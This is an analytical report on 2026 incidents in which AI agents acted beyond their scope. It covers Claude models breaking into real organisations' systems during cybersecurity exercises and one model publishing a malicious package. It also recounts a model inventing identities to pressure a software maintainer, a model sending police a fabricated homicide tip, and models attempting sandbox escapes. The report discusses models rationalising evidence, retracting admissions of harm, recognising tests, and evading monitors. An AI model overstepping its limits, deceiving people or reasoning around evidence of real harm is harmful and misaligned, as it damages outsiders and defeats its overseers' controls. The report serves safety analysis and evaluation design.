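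The Mythos 5 card also contains evidence that ignorance of the rules does not fully explain destructive actions. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model recognises such actions as transgressive while it carries them out, so repeating the rule might achieve little.

The evidence on training is less direct. The most severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved versions that predated Anthropic's most effective training changes, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, so training clearly affects how often an agent acts recklessly. But this does not establish that rewards for completing tasks caused the behaviour. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, changing only how much reward each gets for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. PropensityBench varied the pressure in the prompt but not the models' training.

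The sabotage test offers suggestive evidence about errors in the record, but it lacks a matched record without sabotage for comparison. The Claude Code test has the same limitation. It shows that the source of a session affects the results, but not which part of the session is responsible.

Some causal evidence supports a further explanation, that agents act before they have reasoned enough. Anthropic's researchers strengthened patterns in Mythos Preview's internal activity that correspond to emotions or character traits. According to the unofficial summary, strengthening patterns associated with peacefulness or relaxation shortened the model's reasoning and made destructive actions more common, while strengthening those associated with frustration, paranoia or caution had the opposite effect. Because the researchers changed the model directly, this is better evidence of a cause than a comparison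 between different models. It also suggests that pausing before a risky command could help even when no person is available, provided that the agent uses the pause to check the situation.

### What the tests leave out

The simulated production test uses another language model instead of real servers to generate the result of each command, so the test is safe and easy to repeat. But a simulation includes a hazard like the shared volume at PocketOS only if its designer or the simulating model adds one. The Claude Code sessions are more realistic in this respect because they come from real work.

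Models can also recognise tests. When the outside testers asked Mythos Preview to tell real use from imitations, it was right 78% of the time with one kind of imitation and 74% with another. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it had recognised a test and that this had affected a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Suspecting a test might make a model more careful, or more reckless if it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

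If a model recognised 43% of tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, its failure rate in the remaining tests would be about 1.75 times the reported average. That would not cancel a fall from 25.0% to 0.8% in the simulated production test. Test results could understate failures by more than this, though, if tests differ from ordinary use in ways that affect a model's behaviour without it showing any detectable sign that it recognises the test.

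The biggest omission is what agents do after they cause damage. The Claude Code test ends when the model chooses one action, so it can't show whether an agent that has just deleted the wrong files would stop, tell the user or attempt a repair that makes the loss worse. Anthropic's automated audit covers part of this by scoring simulated conversations for both reckless tool use and deception. The final Mythos Preview never took a destructive action without fully disclosing it, while Opus 4.6 did so several times. To look for the Cruise pattern, Anthropic could reuse its Claude Code sessions, cut them just after the destructive act instead of just before it, and let the model continue for several steps.

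## Claude models in a test network that was open to the internet, 2026

Four incidents in Anthropic's security exercises left records of what models did over many hours, whereas its Claude Code test ended after one action. Anthropic meant its models to attack made-up companies on a closed network, but the network was open to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In driving terms these were domain exits, although nobody had written the domain down as limits that the models could check.

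### Three incidents in July and a fourth in September

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure a model's hacking ability before release, so it ran the models without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access, and neither company noticed.

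Anthropic started checking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which came out on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic grouped the six into three incidents:

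- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. This happened in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, the model copied user records and deleted an account.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
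- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its assigned target, went looking for it and broke into an unrelated company's system.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outside organisation's machine in January 2026. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The fault in the network had therefore existed for about six months before anyone discovered it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

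Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which models do harm after leaving their domain. Calculating that rate requires the number of runs in which a model reached the internet, which Anthropic has not given.

The total number of runs is clearer for a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one security exercise 122 times in July with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. That rate applies to one hard exercise with the filters off.

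### How the models treated evidence that the systems were real

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic's researchers later paused copies of the run at various points and asked the model about its situation. It said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to enter the system. It seems to have assumed that the organisers had arranged this with the company. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

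The researchers also edited the record and let the model continue from there. Adding proof that the company had existed for years made no difference, and the model still acted against the site in about two-thirds of reruns. Adding a notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 had correctly worked out that the system was real, but its behavior depended on whether it had permission, which nobody had specified.

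Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to believing that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

To check how unclear the evidence really was, Anthropic showed each result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had said this about only 1%, had attributed 72% to the simulation, and had not considered the question for the remaining 27%. The 79% and 1% are not fully comparable, because the fresh copies had to give an answer each time. But the 72% shows that the model often considered the question and got it wrong.

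After its target went offline, the internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems, which it took for other competitors' targets. It ended the attack only several hundred actions later, when it recognised the name of a real company and declared that company out of scope.

Reruns suggest that luck had a lot to do with the model's decision to stop, which looked like good judgment in July. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of cases. If each group of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would need about 120 actions for a 50% chance of stopping. If its decisions depend on one another, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might never stop.

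At the start of its run, the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, correctly concluded that the task was now impossible and tried to abort. Aborting was a reasonable fallback, but the command did not work because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside machine. It never called the environment a simulation, but it treated nearly everything it found as part of the exercise.

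### A false statement and a missing rule

A missing rule leaves an agent without guidance, but a false statement is worse in one respect because it gives the agent a reason to draw the wrong conclusion. A model that believes it has no internet access and then loads a real website has to explain how that is possible. Mythos 5 and the research model both concluded that the internet was simulated, and each further real website then only made the simulation seem more elaborate.

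The same difference exists in driving. Suppose a car's ODD allows at most 2.5 mm of rain an hour, and its weather service reports no rain during a downpour. The limit is sound and the car applies it correctly, but the data are wrong, so the car keeps driving. Cruise's mislabelled lane edge was also a data error. Now suppose the service reports the downpour accurately, but the engineers forgot to set a limit for rain. The car again keeps driving. Correcting the weather data would fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires adding a rain limit.

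Engineers can protect a car from bad data by adding an independent source, such as a rain sensor on the windscreen, and a fixed rule for disagreements, such as always using the higher reading. The Claude models had plenty of independent evidence but no such rule for weighing it against the prompt. They had some reason to trust the prompt, however. Security exercises often contain realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July, and many of its training environments really are simulated.

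Anthropic's exercises had both faults. The statement about internet access was false, and the prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The false statement mattered most for Mythos 5 and the research model, which kept calling the internet simulated. Opus 4.7 realized the statement was false but still had no instruction to leave the real company alone.

UK AISI's incident is closer to a simple case of a missing rule. Internet access was intentional, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the access against outsiders. UK AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The missing rule was not the only problem, because in some runs a mistake in the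 prompt made the agent believe that the task had no solution within its scope. However, agents also acted this way in runs with correct instructions.

### Anthropic's two readings of the cause

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The company thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to have believed what they were told, and was encouraged that its most recent model had stopped by itself.

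By 31 August Anthropic had changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems in the models, which the September report examines in detail. Anthropic calls one biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

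Anthropic now says that its July reading made too strong a claim about the models' beliefs, given that it relied mainly on what they wrote in their reasoning. Later experiments gave better evidence. If a false belief had caused Mythos 5's behaviour, correcting the belief should have changed the behaviour. The researchers therefore edited the record at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, making the internet look more obviously real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with publishing stayed at about 45%.

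The model's beliefs still had some influence on what it did. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the registry's server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package there, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated registry to use instead. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near certainty that it was doing harm before it would stop, whereas Koopman's rule for a car after a collision requires evidence of safety.

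The model's answers to questions also gave Anthropic reason to doubt its sincerity. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the figure to 1–2% and continued. When it had first admitted possible harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity, but considers the results inconclusive.

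Training probably played a part. Anthropic had prepared training exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and released the one without because its staff found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more exercises of this general kind had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 scored 4, and the partly trained model from which both were developed scored 6. This comparison is the closest thing so far to an experiment on whether rewarding models for admitting failure makes them safer, but it may not isolate that change, because Mythos 5's final training also penalised unnecessary questions.

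The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly closed network. In ISO 21448 terms, the open network was the triggering condition, and the models' handling of evidence was a functional insufficiency that had been harmless until then. Closing the network removes that trigger, but another could still expose the insufficiency. UK AISI's exercise provided one in the same month. It did not include the false statement, but Mythos 5 again treated real people as part of a simulation.

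Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a METR review from October, concerns a different document and relies on that document alone.

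### Running the scenario again

For the September report, Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents and tested eight models in it. As in Anthropic's simulated production test, another language model generated the result of each action. The task was a capture-the-flag challenge that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A separate set of simulated tasks involving ordinary software and data work tested whether models would try to leave their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run.

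| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic reports 150 capture-the-flag runs. If each model had 150, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ by only about three runs, which could easily be chance. The gap between either of them and Mythos 5 would be hard to explain by chance.

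Anthropic stresses that its two newest models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but both did so more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The improvement therefore reflects how unusually bad Mythos 5 was more than a steady decline in harmful actions. Attempts to leave the sandbox fell more consistently. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on that measure, although by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 was worse. In a comparable test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

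The percentages do not predict what would happen in ordinary use. The model that runs the simulation also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates, and nobody knows how often users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. Anthropic's models did severe harm only in runs where they had described the environment, or the people in it, as fake, which was correct because the runs were simulated. A model that would behave perfectly on the real internet could therefore get the same score as one that convinces itself that every environment is a simulation.

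Replaying the original records avoids part of this problem, because most of their content comes from real systems. Anthropic did this with newer models, using the same method as in its Claude Code test. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 23% of the time. From the equivalent point in the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5.1 declined about three-quarters of the time. How well a model does evidently depends a good deal on the situation.

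### Writing limits that an agent can follow

Anthropic's August guidance for organisations that test its unreleased models contains several rules about specification. The simplest is that evaluators should phrase a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".

| Wording in the prompt | If the network is closed | If somebody left it open |
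|---|---|---|
| "You do not have internet access" | True, and the agent can't connect anyway | False, and the agent may take real websites for part of the exercise |
| "You should not access the internet" | The agent has no opportunity to break the rule | The rule still applies, and connecting breaks it |

Unlike a description, an instruction does not depend on its writer being right about the environment. It also gives a monitor something definite to check.

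An agent can still rationalise breaking an instruction. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry did not really count as attacking the registry. Evaluators should therefore also state what is in scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the parts of the network the model may use. Anthropic tried a strict version of this on Mythos 5 by adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. This is the opposite of ISO 34503's default, which includes whatever the developer does not exclude. The strict default suits a security exercise, in which the organisers know every legitimate target. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that has to find useful websites on its own.

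The reminder worked well only when the model had just read it. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before choosing an action, 55% of the time when there was one step in between, and 40% of the time when there were three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

These results look discouraging for limits that appear only in the opening prompt, since Mythos 5's run contained more than 1,800 actions. However, the researchers added the reminder after the model had chosen a harmful course, and an agent that knows the limit from the beginning might never choose that course. But models in the simulated challenge broke their stated scope, so an operator would be wise to state the limits at the start and have the harness repeat them before risky actions.

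Under the guidance, evaluators should also check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. They should examine its configuration and then have the model try to get out, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If Anthropic and Irregular had tested the connection, they would have learned that the statement in the prompt was false before any model relied on it.

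Evaluators should confirm that a challenge has a solution, because agents whose target is offline tend to look for other ways to finish. The incidents support this advice but also show that a check at the start may not be enough. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, in the middle of the run, and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target.

An agent therefore also needs a way to give up that works at any point. Anthropic tested such a fallback, in the driving sense of the term, by telling the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model gave up within four turns in every rerun that started when its target disappeared, but within ten turns in only 40% of reruns that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.

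### Whether an agent can detect its own exit

To respond to its own domain exit, an agent has to notice the evidence, draw the right conclusion and change what it is doing. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence in isolation but usually failed to draw the conclusion during the run. Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was real but did not change what it was doing.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) reports a more direct test of whether Mythos 5 acted on what it knew. The researchers added facts to the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on during the July attack, showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then asked some copies of the model about the situation and let others continue the task in a simulation. With about four additions, the copies that were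 questioned mostly said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with 16 additions, every copy that continued the task kept attacking. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", 3 of 25 copies still attacked.

Other models besides Mythos 5 have this problem. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it did better partly because it more often noticed that it might be in an alignment test. For the OpenAI models, the mismatch between what they said and what they did was less clear when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

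These results suggest a simple safeguard. A harness could pause the agent before a risky action, ask a separate copy the question about real-world harm, and block the action if the answer is yes. The copy would need to see the evidence without the agent's long justification, which can mislead readers. One of Anthropic's monitors, another language model, flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 record when the model's reasoning was included and about half when it was removed. Removing the reasoning is not always better, though. In the research model's run, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had identified it in its reasoning.

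On this evidence, an operator can't rely on an agent to detect that it has left its domain and stop. Some agents will do so some of the time, which is useful as an extra layer, but the main check belongs outside the model. UK AISI likewise says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

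This check is straightforward in a closed exercise, since a firewall can block connections to outside addresses without knowing what the agent believes. It is harder when the agent needs the internet for its work. UK AISI opened the connection so that agents could download tools, and it is now building finer controls. A list of permitted sites would stop many unwanted connections. But GitHub, where Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer, is also a common source of tools, so a limit based on addresses alone would either block useful work there or leave the maintainer exposed.

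## A false police tip and the limits of lists of forbidden actions

When an agent needs the open internet, an operator may let it visit any site but forbid certain actions. Anthropic did this in an automated test in July 2026. The agent apparently broke none of the stated rules, yet it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide.

### What the instructions left open

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

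On 18 July the model came across a police tip form on a page about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website didn't describe the perpetrator. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

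This is a specification gap because the situation occurred in use and the requirements specified no behaviour for it. The empty name field made the message an anonymous tip, yet it was consistent with the rule about personal data. The Replit case differs because the user had told the agent not to touch anything.

It is unclear from the list whether "destructive" covers lying. In software, the word usually means deleting or damaging something. A false tip could also count as destructive, since it can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and on that reading the model did break a rule. The word is as vague as "unsafe" in the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues criticised.

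An obvious repair would be to add "Do not submit forms". That would have stopped this tip, but the original instructions also left the model free to:

- vote repeatedly in a town's online poll
- add an invented fact to a wiki that anyone can edit
- report a stranger's post as abusive
- click on advertisements, which can cost the advertiser money each time
- tell a shop's live chat that one of its products had injured someone

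Only some of these acts involve a form, so the new rule would not stop the rest. It would also block harmless work, because a search box is usually a form too. The operator would have to make an exception for searches, and perhaps another for filters and currency converters.

A rule about consequences, such as "Send nothing that a person might read and act on", covers more cases than a list of forbidden actions, but the model has to work out who will receive what it sends. For tests like this one, an operator can more simply use saved copies of web pages, where nothing the model submits reaches anyone.

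### From the July disclosures to the October report

Anthropic found the tip because it kept widening a search that had begun with its models' break-ins during security exercises.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | An Anthropic model submits a visa application on a live US government website |
| 18 July | Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing transcripts and stops its cybersecurity evaluations |
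| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three security incidents |
| August | An Anthropic model submits 19 more visa applications |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its first repairs |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth security incident and a much wider search |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report and announces that it has switched off live internet access for internal evaluations |

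Anthropic's first repairs mainly strengthened containment. It built a classifier, a program that recognises when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

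Haiku 4.5 did not need to escape from anything to reach the police form. Even if the classifier had been running on 18 July, it would probably not have blocked an ordinary form submission.

The visa applications are better evidence of what the repairs missed, because most of them came after the first disclosures. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that the department had processed none of the 20 applications. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that practice environments had failed to load. If so, the agent lost its intended tool and used the real website instead. Both cases ended with a false form at a public agency, but no tool had failed before the police tip, so a repair for broken practice sites would not have prevented it.

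In September, Anthropic was still looking mainly for serious break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review them. Anthropic judged that the behaviour behind the break-ins was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

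Reviewers then turned to less severe cases (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these cases into four categories: exploiting a software flaw on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and getting around limits in a web-reading tool. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the break-ins and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

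However, these cases arose in ordinary work, such as web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection, according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Most involved what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude gets around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. The September judgment may still be right about break-ins, but milder overreach can evidently occur outside security exercises.

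This explains why Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its earlier repairs were designed mostly for environments that should have been closed, while many of the newly reviewed tests had internet access on purpose. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every case in the October report in tests. Its engineers already knew about those cases, so the result is only weak evidence that the tools would block an unfamiliar one.

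Cutting the connection also prevents harmful actions on outside websites that nobody has thought of yet. In this respect it resembles Waymo's decision to restrict freeway driving while it worked on a repair. But Anthropic can no longer observe its models on the live web, where many customers use them. Those customers can't do the same if their agents need to find current information or make bookings.

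### Whether patching can keep up

Patching a system after each incident lowers the remaining failure rate quickly if most failures come from a few common situations, but slowly if they come from many rare ones. General-purpose agents probably face a wider range of rare situations than robotaxis, because each new task can involve a different website, set of files or combination of tools. In Anthropic's test, the model invented the tasks itself, so nearly every run could be a new situation.

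Agents also run in thousands of different deployments. Waymo can update its whole fleet in days, but an agent's operator often controls its instructions and credentials, and sometimes its harness. Adding a sentence to Anthropic's own test prompt therefore doesn't make other operators' deployments safer.

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million tasks, and 1,000 operators each run 1,000 tasks a month. Together they would meet it about once a month, but a single operator would wait 1,000 months on average, or more than 80 years. If operators do not share their incidents, almost all will first meet the situation with no repair in place.

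Replacing models frequently makes the problem worse. An early version of Opus 4.6 was in testing in January 2026, and by July developers were using Opus 5, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in between. A new model may avoid its predecessor's mistakes but make others. In Anthropic's simulated security challenge, for example, Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.7. An operator who had learned from experience where Opus 4.7 needed supervision could not have assumed that the same precautions would be enough for Opus 4.8.

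How long a fix lasts therefore depends partly on where engineers make it. A warning written for one model's weakness may be useless for the next model, but Railway's 48-hour delay before deleting a volume works whichever model sends the request. Using a credential without access to production data also keeps working when the model changes.

Developers, unlike their customers, can search huge numbers of transcripts for rare failures and then retrain a model to improve every deployment that uses it. Robotaxi companies do something similar when they improve pedestrian detection, which helps in many situations that nobody listed. How well this works depends on whether the developer recognises the failures and whether the training generalises.

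Outsiders can't yet tell how well this works for Anthropic. Rijo points out that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs in which the behaviours appeared. Without those figures, they can't estimate how often the behaviours still occur or check whether the rate is falling. The sequence from July to October does show that repairs for one group of incidents left other kinds untouched, so patching individual situations is unlikely to be enough for agents with open-ended tasks.

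### Principles in place of longer lists

The main reply to this argument is that a language model, unlike a conventional driving program, can understand what a rule is for. Haiku 4.5's instructions banned purchases, accounts, personal data and destructive submissions. A careful human tester would probably infer from this list that the test should not affect other people, and would not submit the police form. If training could make models draw such inferences reliably, operators would not need to list every harmful act.

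Models can extend a rule in this way, but they don't always do it in time. The PocketOS agent recognised that a ban on destructive git commands also covered deleting storage volumes only after it had deleted one. Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system when it saw them in isolation, but it still attacked that system during a long run. An agent has to apply a principle before it acts, often while it is concentrating on something else.

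Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, contains a principle of this kind. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. This principle addresses the persistence behind most of the October cases. For example, a model that cannot obtain data without paying a fee should report that it could not finish.

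The principle would not have stopped the police tip, though, because Haiku 4.5 faced no obstacle and had no rule to work around. It could complete its task and still comply with the principle. Preventing the tip would have required a second principle, such as considering who will receive a message and what they might do in response.

Even where Microsoft's principle applies, a model must distinguish a restriction from a fault. Looking for another copy of a public document is good work when the link is broken, but looking for a way around a paywall is not. Both the broken link and the paywall may appear to the agent as a failed request. An agent that stopped at every failed request would be safe but nearly useless, and one that treated every failed request as a fault would repeat the behaviour in the October report.

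Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication, so the code offers no evidence yet about how models behave under it. *Teaching Claude why* offers some evidence from Anthropic's attempts to stop models from blackmailing people in a simulated office, a test in which Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic eventually chose training examples that were quite unlike the test. In these examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by violating norms or undermining oversight.

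Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that evaluation, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. This is encouraging, because models that had only memorised their training examples should have done worse on a test unlike those examples. But Haiku 4.5 also sent the false tip, so learning not to blackmail an executive did not ensure that it would consider the effects of submitting a form that seemed routine.

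Admittedly, the blackmail test presents a conflict between the model's goals and other people's interests, while the web test had no obvious conflict. A model might reason well about a moral dilemma and still overlook a harm that nothing in the task points to. Researchers could test this by showing a fresh copy of Haiku 4.5 the completed form and asking who might read it. If the copy immediately objected, the problem would be in applying the principle, not in understanding it.

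A follow-up to the blackmail research, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, provides further evidence against broad generalisation. It describes new simulated settings in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human intermediary. It also reports progress on the original test, but that progress evidently did not eliminate related failures in other scenarios.

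Models can also generalise bad behaviour learned in training. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. The company later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such weaknesses. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models all misbehaved less.

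This experiment supports the idea that training can change behaviour in situations nobody listed. It also means that other things the model has learned can weaken the effect of a written principle. For example, a code that requires a model to accept failure will have less effect if many of the model's training tasks reward getting around obstacles.

Lists are still useful alongside principles. In Anthropic's reruns of the July incidents, an explicit prohibition reduced Opus 4.7's activity against a real company to zero. A ban can work well for an act its author foresaw, and a harness can sometimes enforce it without relying on the model's judgment. Principles are most valuable in the remaining cases, where the operator has no specific rule to enforce and currently little assurance that the model will behave well.

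The report concedes that training alone is not yet sufficient, at least in the short term. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* adds that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but that vague tasks arise every day in real use. For these reasons, Anthropic too combines training with classifiers and other safeguards.

### Detection and the duty to report

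The police received the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, but it ended up as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 7 October as the date the company notified the police, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". It found no sign of a breach in its systems but objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a witness.

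A weakness in Anthropic's earlier monitoring may explain much of the delay. In August Anthropic acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews 1% of its transcripts, it has a 1% chance of catching an event that happens once. A false tip is also hard to find by searching for break-ins, because it involves no stolen password or damaged server. Detecting one requires understanding the text and recognising that the form is real.

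Legal duties to report would have made little difference here. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

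The tip does not appear to meet this definition, since nobody acted on it. It might have if the police had detained an innocent person as a result. The Act also exempts testing before a model goes on the market, which could exclude some incidents with unreleased models, though Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law applies only to models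 trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that a small model such as Haiku 4.5 might not reach. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

These laws therefore do not cover many of the near-misses that other developers could learn from, much as NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force asked for more disclosure, saying that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that this was "not optional". But the statement does not define an incident, and Curi and colleagues note that it leaves enforcement and penalties unclear.

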